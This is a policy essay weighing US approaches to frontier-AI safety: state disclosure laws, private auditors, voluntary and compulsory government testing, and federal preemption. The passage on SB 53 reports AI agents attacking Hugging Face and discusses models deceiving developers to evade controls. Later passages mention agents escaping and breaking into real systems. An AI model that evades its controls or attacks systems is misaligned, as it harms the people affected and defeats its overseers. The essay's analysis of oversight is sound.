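California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

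| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

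SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own plan for measuring and addressing catastrophic risks and protecting its models from theft. California doesn't decide whether the plan is good enough, but it can fine a company that breaks its own plan or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. This resembles enforcing contracts and punishing fraud, which nearly all libertarians want a government to do. The drawback is that a company can avoid fines by promising very little.

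The law also covers models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use.

Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack under this law only if the agents' behavior had also met the deception conditions. The law probably needs a broader definition, since the current one may not cover the best-known near miss so far.

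The main economic argument for disclosure comes from George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. A developer that spends heavily on safety has the same problem when customers can't see the difference between its model and a careless rival's. If both companies must publish their safety plans and report accidents, customers and investors can reward the safer one. Disclosure rules don't require officials to know which precautions are best, so people who share Friedrich Hayek's views can support them more comfortably than most regulation.

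Dean Ball made a similar case in a 2024 article for Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried than Ball about loss of control. They called for AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced systems. They could agree because disclosure is useful whichever of them is right. If the danger is small, published test results will help show that, and if it is large, people will find out sooner.

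Akerlof's argument is weaker for catastrophes, because most victims would be strangers who never bought the product. A customer might choose a cheap model that is slightly more likely to help a terrorist. Disclosure can protect strangers indirectly, by giving insurers data and plaintiffs evidence of what a careful company does. But this protects them only to the extent that lawsuits and insurance work.

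Some on the right object that the government may not force people to speak. TheBlaze makes this argument against the GUARD Act, a bill that would require chatbots to give users federally mandated messages in every interaction. SB 53 instead lets each company choose its own words. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, and a report that an AI agent broke into a hospital would probably qualify.

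Requiring a company to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to a First Amendment challenge than requiring it to publish facts, because the assessment is an opinion on a subject people bitterly dispute. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested. California could reply that a company's security plans are much closer to ordinary facts about a product than its opinions about hate speech are.

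Another objection is that such laws are hard to repeal. An essay in Lawfare argues that states describe laws like SB 53 as experiments but write them without expiry dates, so nobody has to check whether they worked. It also warns that rules can keep new companies out of frontier research. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most new companies from the heaviest duties, but it doesn't make the law any less permanent. An expiry date could lead legislators to update the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so a threshold that catches the most dangerous models today may miss them in a few years.

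The Competitive Enterprise Institute would object to almost any federal role. Its *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* argues that the real problem with AI is government, not private misbehavior or a lack of oversight. A reader who agrees will see a disclosure law as the first step toward something worse. That is possible, but the records companies publish would also help people argue against stricter rules if the models turned out to be safe.

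### Private auditors

Companies choose what to put in a public report. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version of its risk report. This is a good argument for letting outsiders check confidential evidence, but free-market writers still have to decide who those outsiders should be.

In his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes private bodies that the government would authorize and oversee. A developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards, inspect the developer and certify it if it met them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing their models. Developers that didn't join could still sell their models, but without this protection.

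This suits Ball's principles because inspectors who specialize in AI can change their standards faster than Congress can change a law, and developers can leave an inspection body that makes foolish demands. The state also gets some assurance about catastrophic risk without putting officials inside the companies, and Ball hopes this will make it less tempted to take them over.

The plan depends on developers fearing lawsuits. If courts rarely hold a company responsible for what its customers do, protection from such suits is worth little and few companies will join. If courts become harsh, nearly every company will join, and the law will then do less to deter them from releasing models that criminals can use. The private bodies would have to make up for that lost deterrence. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a company whose own agent escaped could still be sued.

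The bodies' incentives are the biggest problem. Like cyber insurers, they would compete for customers, who may prefer the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that soon collapsed. Ball wants the government to be able to withdraw a lax body's authority. Suppose a body could earn an extra $20 million a year by being lenient with developers, and would lose a business worth $100 million if officials caught it. Leniency is profitable unless officials have a better than 20% chance of catching it each year. Their chance may be lower than that if the only clear evidence of leniency is a catastrophe.

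An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors assigned at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and their factories polluted less. But this remedy takes away the developer's freedom to choose its auditor, which is part of what makes Ball's plan attractive to free-market writers. Repeating some of the auditors' tests would be easier to add to the plan.

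The White House accord has the same problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire an auditor that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit to things the company expected to pass. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly.

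Both articles are by people in the auditing business, and Desai's firm sells the kind of accredited AI audit she recommends. A public choice theorist will notice that strict qualifications for auditors would keep out her competitors. But she also suggests that auditors disclose their business ties and explain what they did not examine, which would cost little and would be hard to use against a new auditing firm.

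### Voluntary testing by the government

The federal government's testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI has agreements with most frontier companies to test their models before release, but it cannot stop a release.

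Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who strongly opposes licensing, accepts these tests. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he describes CAISI as an "early alert system" and says the tests give people some confidence in companies' safety claims. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute has gone further, asking Congress to fund the government's testers. CAISI had only about $10 million a year in its early days, much less than its British counterpart. Mahmood's request makes sense for a national-security conservative, who wants the government to know what American and Chinese models can do. A free-market writer might worry that a bigger agency would look for more to regulate, but if officials are going to act on fears about a model anyway, it is better for them to have good test results.

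The White House tried to expand this testing after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes the first attempt. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 that would have let companies give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The White House canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that a voluntary system could turn into a licensing requirement and give China the lead. Others in the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had wanted Trump to sign.

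Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They still saw merit in some objections, including one from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent 90 days under review, testers would have been reviewing about six models at any time. A 30-day window would cut that to two.

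On June 2 Trump signed an order that kept almost everything from the leaked draft (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The main change was to shorten the 90-day period to 30 days. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (NewsBusters 2026) reports that Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. If a company expects rivals to match a new model in six months, a 90-day wait could use up half its lead, compared with a sixth for a 30-day wait.

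Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, let the government use the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public might wait longer than that.

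The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so officials could miss a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens or deceiving its operators but not at hacking. Sacks said the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" such as Mythos, not to every new version of an existing model.

Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from using Section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not limit their other powers, so Sacks overstated the clause when he said it "expressly forbids" licensing. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce against the government in court. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) adds that the order does not explain what happens to a company that declines to take part.

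Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. They may have thought it sensible, but large companies probably also find it easier to deal with the NSA than small ones do.

### Models under review

The government soon used its other powers. In June, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Anthropic maintained that officials had already helped to test Fable and had assured the company that it was safe. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that another company had told the government about the jailbreak, and that officials justified the ban with verbal evidence instead of an expert report. Officials lifted the ban after private negotiations, and Fable returned with stronger safeguards that sent requests to weaker models more often. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

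These safeguards may have made Fable safer, but outsiders can't tell how much. The public doesn't know which test Fable failed in June or passed in July. So other developers learned that the government might act against them, but not how to avoid it.

In August the administration presented the companies with a detailed framework for reviews but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk, but nobody has clearly defined those terms. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

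That last rule restricts what a company does with its model before release. But a model that is likely to cause trouble inside the company will probably have had months to do so by the time it is ready to launch. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could do little about Chinese models anyway. But smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", and these developers may be unable to get that approval for open models.

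Thierer called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Supporters of regulation also object to the secrecy, and Representative Lori Trahan wants to move oversight to a civilian agency where people can see and question it. Keeping the hacking tests classified can be justified, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass them. The reasons for keeping the definitions and the rights of companies under review secret are less clear.

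Ball had warned in May that without an order, the government would get its access through back channels, in an "opaque and essentially lawless" way. The summer's events suggest that an order that doesn't limit the government's other powers doesn't prevent this.

### Compulsory evaluation

A few days before Trump cancelled the May ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures urged him to make testing mandatory. Populists who distrust AI companies have little reason to let those companies decide whether to take part in testing.

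Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), which comes from outside the right, makes a more general case for compulsion. A voluntary system works for developers who already want to cooperate, but the most dangerous developer may be one who doesn't, or who changes its mind later. The article argues that hacking is a good place to start testing because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, while a test of whether a model might deceive its operators is much harder to design.

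The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would make testing compulsory for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, would test them for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile countries. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and anyone who broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day.

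The minimum fine is small for a large company. Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million a day would be about half a percent of its revenue. A small developer might not survive a month of such fines. The ban on releasing the model would matter more to a large company than the fine, because it threatens all of the revenue from that model.

The bill doesn't require a license, because a developer has to submit to the tests but doesn't need a certificate that its model is safe. But the department would also draw up options for a permanent system, and the bill lists "potential nationalization" among the measures the department should consider to prevent or manage superintelligence. Ball and Thierer both dread nationalization, so that phrase alone would give them a reason to oppose the bill. They could also argue that a government holding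 copies of every frontier model would already be much of the way to nationalization.

A populist might still prefer that an elected government control these models rather than a company. A narrower bill could partly address both concerns by letting officials test models on the company's computers without taking copies. Like the liability bills, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

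### An FDA for AI

Licensing became a serious possibility in Washington in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the president's National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models before release "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration lets a company sell a new medicine only after trials show that it is safe and effective. Hawley had already endorsed licensing for advanced AI in 2023, in a framework he published with Blumenthal.

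The comparison was bound to annoy free-market economists, who have criticized the FDA for decades. They argue that officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed if they approve a harmful drug, while people who die because a good drug was delayed never learn that it could have saved them. Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) applies this argument to AI, warning that approval rules would hold back promising uses as they held back promising medicines.

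Defenders of the FDA usually mention thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. The United States escaped the worst of it because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug. Regulators can err by delaying a good product, as Peltzman argued, or by approving a dangerous one like thalidomide, and the right balance depends on which mistake would be worse. A year's delay would probably do more harm than a bad release for an accounting model, but the bad release might well be worse for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

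A difference between drugs and AI models also weakens the libertarian case against Hassett. Libertarians object to the FDA partly because they believe a sick person should be free to risk his own life on an untested drug. But a model that helps criminals endangers people who never chose to use it, so rules for such models are more like rules for storing explosives than rules about which drugs patients may take.

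A better objection is that reviewing models before release would take too long. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, whereas AI companies often develop a new model in months. Even a one-year review would leave models out of date by the time they were released. Congress could set a deadline after which a company may release its model, but then complicated models might get the least thorough review relative to their risks.

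AEI doubts that officials could certify a model as safe. Developers with full access to their own models can't predict every failure, so a certificate would give people "at most a false sense of security". Established companies could also afford one more easily than their smaller rivals. The objection about false security is a good one, because testing can find dangers but can't prove that there are none. But it applies equally to a company's own assurances, and a government can still refuse to allow a model that is already known to be capable of bringing down a power grid.

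The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries most that officials could use model approvals as leverage. If a company can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including changes to what the model may say. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern.

Sacks answered Hassett by denying that the June order was an "FDA for AI". But Londoño thinks the administration has built "a licensing system in disguise" that is in some ways worse than the FDA, because a company that refuses voluntary tests can expect retaliation. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and follow an established procedure under congressional oversight. An AI company has no such protection if officials can use export controls or a supply-chain designation against it whenever they like.

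Londoño still opposes an FDA for AI. He wants Congress to write a law that applies only to significant risks, limits what officials may do and lets companies challenge their decisions. His position is close to Ball's, though he reached it because he saw the government misuse its discretion, not because he especially fears the models. Getting such a law through Congress could be difficult. The Cato Institute had criticized a 291-page federal draft as "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation" because it also included rules on children's safety and digital copies of people.

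### What 24 experts thought

There is little evidence about which of these measures would reduce catastrophic risk, because most are new or still proposals. In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of measure. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, March 2026) reports the results. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds, in this case three, and can revise their answers in light of what the group thinks.

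The experts were most hopeful about incentives to find and disclose risks, and about voluntary safety standards. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI were the least promising. But they weren't very hopeful about any of the measures, and by the end they were more doubtful that most of them were feasible. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

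This ranking is weaker support for free-market writers than it seems, because the experts judged each measure's feasibility as well as its desirability. A mandatory audit could rank low because it wouldn't work or because Congress would never require one, and the difference should matter to a writer trying to change Congress's mind. With only 24 experts, two or three who felt strongly could also have shifted the results.

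The experts also answered more than a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos and before models from four companies broke into real systems. These events might have increased their support for mandatory rules, or the ban on Fable might have reduced it. Their forecast has held up better, because most progress since then has come from two state laws and a voluntary accord.

Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors, which would protect outside researchers from being sued or prosecuted for looking for dangerous flaws in a model. This ought to appeal to free-market writers more than anything else on RAND's list, because it would remove a legal threat instead of adding one and let anyone with the skill test a model without waiting for CAISI or an auditor to do it.

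## Should states or Washington make the rules?

In the United States, only state laws require frontier developers to publish safety plans. California and New York passed such laws first, and Illinois has since passed one that also requires audits. Conservatives disagree about whether states should write these laws, and both sides can appeal to principles that date back to the Constitution.

### Two principles

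Federalists see the states as governments in their own right that kept the powers the Constitution did not give to Washington. James Madison thought this division gave people's rights a "double security", since each level of government would restrain the other. People who dislike their state's laws can also move to another state. States can try different policies and copy the ones that work. This reasoning extends Friedrich Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge from markets to legislatures.

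The rival principle is that Americans share a single market. In the 1780s some states taxed goods moving to or from neighboring states, and the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop this. On this view, a Texas company shouldn't have to satisfy New York legislators, whom no Texan elected, before it can sell to the whole country.

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the most famous statement of the federalist idea in 1932, that a state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". School reforms usually meet that condition, but frontier AI doesn't, because a model that escapes from a developer in a state with lax rules can attack a hospital in a state with strict ones.

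States also have poor incentives when harm crosses their borders. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies $10 billion and prevent $20 billion of expected losses nationwide. California has about 11.5% of the population, so its residents would save about $2.3 billion. If half the cost fell on Californians, they would pay $5 billion, so the state would have reason to reject a rule that is good for the country. A state with 3% of the population and no AI companies would save $600 million and pay almost nothing. But it would also gain from a rule that cost the industry $10 billion and prevented only $1 billion of losses. Congress represents both those who pay and those who benefit, so in principle it should do better, though public choice theorists will doubt that it weighs costs and benefits honestly.

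### What the Constitution allows

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal laws supreme, so Congress can say in a statute which state laws it overrides, and courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. Congress can override state laws without putting much in their place. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. A preemption statute has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a federal right to do something. A statute that only forbids states to pass AI laws might therefore face a challenge under a doctrine that conservative justices built.

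If Congress does nothing, opponents of a state law can challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge under this doctrine to a California ban on selling meat from the offspring of tightly penned sows, almost all of which live in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a law isn't invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere, and Justice Clarence Thomas has long argued that the doctrine has no basis in the Constitution. California's frontier AI law treats local and outside companies alike, so it would probably survive a similar challenge.

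The pork case also shows how one large state can set national policy. Few farmers will keep separate herds for California, and a developer is even less likely to train a separate model for it. Other states have copied California's text. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois "substantially identical" to California's. On catastrophic risk, companies therefore face something close to a single rule, written in California. That weakens the complaint about fifty conflicting laws, but people in the other states can still object that they had no vote.

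### From the moratorium to the executive order

According to the law firm Pillsbury, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" on taxes and spending in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it so that states that kept regulating AI risked losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and others. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

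Republican senators cared less about states' rights than the margin suggests. The compromise had already collapsed, and even Cruz voted for removal. Still, anyone worried about catastrophe had an obvious reason to object to the moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules in exchange for the state ones. Republicans tried to put preemption in the annual defense bill that December and failed again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

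Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which complains of "50 discordant" state standards. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure:

- The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
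- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose some broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
- Other agencies consider withholding grants from states unless they agree not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would preempt state ones.
- The president's advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress.

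Each of these has legal limits. The task force can only ask judges to strike laws down, and the dormant Commerce Clause, which the order mentions, has been a weak basis for a challenge since the pork case. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can't add conditions to a grant unless Congress has allowed it to. An agency's rules can preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency, and Congress created the communications commission to oversee radio, telephones and the like. Many conservatives spent years asking courts to stop agencies from stretching old statutes in this way.

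The draft bill had to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the order doesn't prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law. David Sacks promised that the task force wouldn't sue, saying "we're not pushing back on that," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Steve Bannon was not reassured, and criticized Sacks in a text message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

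### In court

In the first important ruling of 2026, a federal judge refused on March 5 to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data while a lawsuit against it continued. Elon Musk's xAI had sued, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. The judge criticized the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The decision is preliminary, but it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to use the same arguments against California's safety law.

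In April xAI also sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order criticizes by name. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to discriminate. The department's civil rights chief, Harmeet Dhillon, said the government would not "stand on the sidelines", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

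No judge decided whether that was true. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and the court protected companies from penalties in the meantime (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one. The administration could fairly count this as a victory, since the lawsuit helped change the law. But a law about pathogens or escaping agents doesn't mention race or sex, so the equal protection argument would be useless against it.

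### The case for a national rule

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued since 2024 for a "learning period", a few years in which states would leave AI alone while Congress worked out a national policy. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first months of 2025, most of them in the states. New companies may not be able to hire lawyers to follow them all, as large companies can, so a patchwork of state laws can protect large companies from competition much as regulatory capture does.

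Thierer cites two precedents. In 1998 Congress temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access, and in 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration for several years from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft. The second precedent supports his argument for most uses of AI but undermines it for catastrophes. Congress let passengers accept the danger of an experimental rocket, but it kept the rules that protect people on the ground. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who, like those on the ground, had not accepted the risk.

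Swanson and Richards of the Heritage Foundation compare the dispute to thirty years of arguments over broadband and internet regulation, and think the stakes are higher because AI has more uses. They don't say which powers states should keep. Their gratitude for divided government is hard to reconcile with a very broad preemption law.

The White House made the national-security case on March 20, 2026, in a short legislative framework sent to Congress. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and concluded that states should not regulate it. States would keep their general fraud and consumer-protection laws, their power over where data centers go, and control of their own use of AI. But they could not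 punish a developer for crimes that other people commit with its model, which would limit lawsuits over misuse.

The most convincing argument for federal authority over catastrophic risk is that states are poorly equipped to manage it. They have no intelligence agencies and can't classify tests of a model's hacking ability as secret. Bullock adds that Illinois has passed an auditing law but lacks the staff and expertise to run a complicated program for companies based elsewhere. He also points to xAI's "barebones" safety plan, which California has to accept.

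However, these arguments support a federal rule; they don't justify removing state rules before one exists, which the framework came close to proposing. It opposed creating any new federal regulator for AI and asked mainly that security agencies be able to understand frontier models. If Congress had enacted it as written, a developer might have owed the public less information about catastrophic risks than before.

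### Republican states

State Republicans led much of the opposition to the 2025 moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote a similar letter, as did 260 legislators from all fifty states. Their main argument was that Congress had spent years failing to pass laws on privacy and social media, so there was little reason to trust a promise that it would soon regulate AI.

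The clearest federalist opposition to Trump came from Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies, and pointed out in December 2025 that an executive order can't override a state legislature. He proposed an "AI bill of rights", including parental controls on chatbots and limits on using people's likenesses without permission. The state senate passed a version in March 2026. The house, also Republican-controlled, did not take it up, because its speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI to Washington.

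Trump's order therefore had an effect in Florida without having legal force, because some Republican legislators chose to follow the president. The bill mostly addressed harms to Floridians from products sold in Florida, which a state can handle without much affecting anyone else. It had little to do with catastrophe. When the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, he relied on existing law, which most preemption proposals would leave in place.

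Utah is a better test, because legislators there did try to regulate catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who used to work at Google, sponsored HB 286. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. In February 2026 the White House sent the state senate's Republican leader a short note calling the bill "unfixable", and the bill did not pass.

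The White House had no power to block Utah's bill, and it offered no federal safety rule to replace it. Someone who thinks only Washington should handle catastrophic risk can defend the White House's intervention only by assuming that Washington was about to act. The bill was also close to California's law, so it would have added little to the patchwork of state laws.

Utah had earlier shown how a state can experiment with less regulation. Under a 2024 law, a company can ask a state AI office to relax a rule for a limited time while officials monitor the results. Free-market writers who complain about state governments are usually thinking of California and New York, but a federalist can reply that a single national rule might resemble the rules those states write.

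The record so far partly supports the laboratory argument. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do had become law. This counts against the fear that states will compete to overregulate AI. But a worried federalist could conclude from the same record that states haven't yet tried anything strong enough to teach us much.

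### Montana's right to compute

Montana has the most libertarian AI law in the country, the Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. It allows the state and its local governments to restrict lawful use of computers only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws restricting speech, and few laws pass it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of mostly conservative state legislators, has offered other states a model version of the act.

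Preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that a rule is "demonstrably necessary", because free-market writers and their critics disagree about whether anyone has demonstrated the danger. A rule against helping people make known pathogens would probably pass, but a limit on the size of training runs might well fail if it were justified by a forecast that a larger model might escape control. The act puts the burden of proof on the government, much as Murray Rothbard would.

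The act protects people only from governments in Montana, so Congress could still restrict computing there. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the act or make an exception to it, because an ordinary statute can't bind future legislators.

Even this law requires whoever deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as a dam or part of the power grid, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognized guidance, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but a plan prepared under federal rules satisfies the requirement. The bill as introduced was stricter and would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI and return the facility to human control.

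Kristian Stout's question about where a risk attaches helps in assessing Montana's law, which regulates the dam, where a failure would hurt people, and leaves the model's developer alone. Free-market writers can accept this because the operator knows the facility and chose to let a machine run it. But operators may write the policy after they have deployed the system, and a written policy won't help much if nobody can take back control. The duty also applies only if the operator has put an AI in charge, so the operator of a dam run by people would have no duty under this section, though an AI agent could still break in from outside.

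### The Obernolte-Trahan proposals

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and now offered federal safety rules in return for preemption.

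According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". They would keep general laws, common-law remedies such as product liability, and laws on how people use AI.

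State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says this would prevent the federal government from being "a single point of failure". State enforcement should appeal to federalists who distrust whoever runs the Justice Department, though it wouldn't let states write any of the rules.

Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but would do more harm than good as written because it preempts too much state law. The draft defines development broadly enough to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. Courts also tend to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because in practice the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the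 same reasoning, courts might strike down a state chatbot law that companies could obey only by retraining their models. Bullock expects the draft to override part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, a result few conservatives would want.

He is even more concerned about laws that states have not yet written. Models will be more capable in 2028, and states might respond with rules that would have no chance of passing today. A three-year ban would block those rules during years that could matter a great deal. One advantage of the expiry date is that companies would have to keep negotiating with Congress to extend the protection.

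Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States could still pass laws on children, the use of AI and their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office.

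| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | No new regulator |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors |
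| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Much the same, plus emergency orders |

### How good is the compromise?

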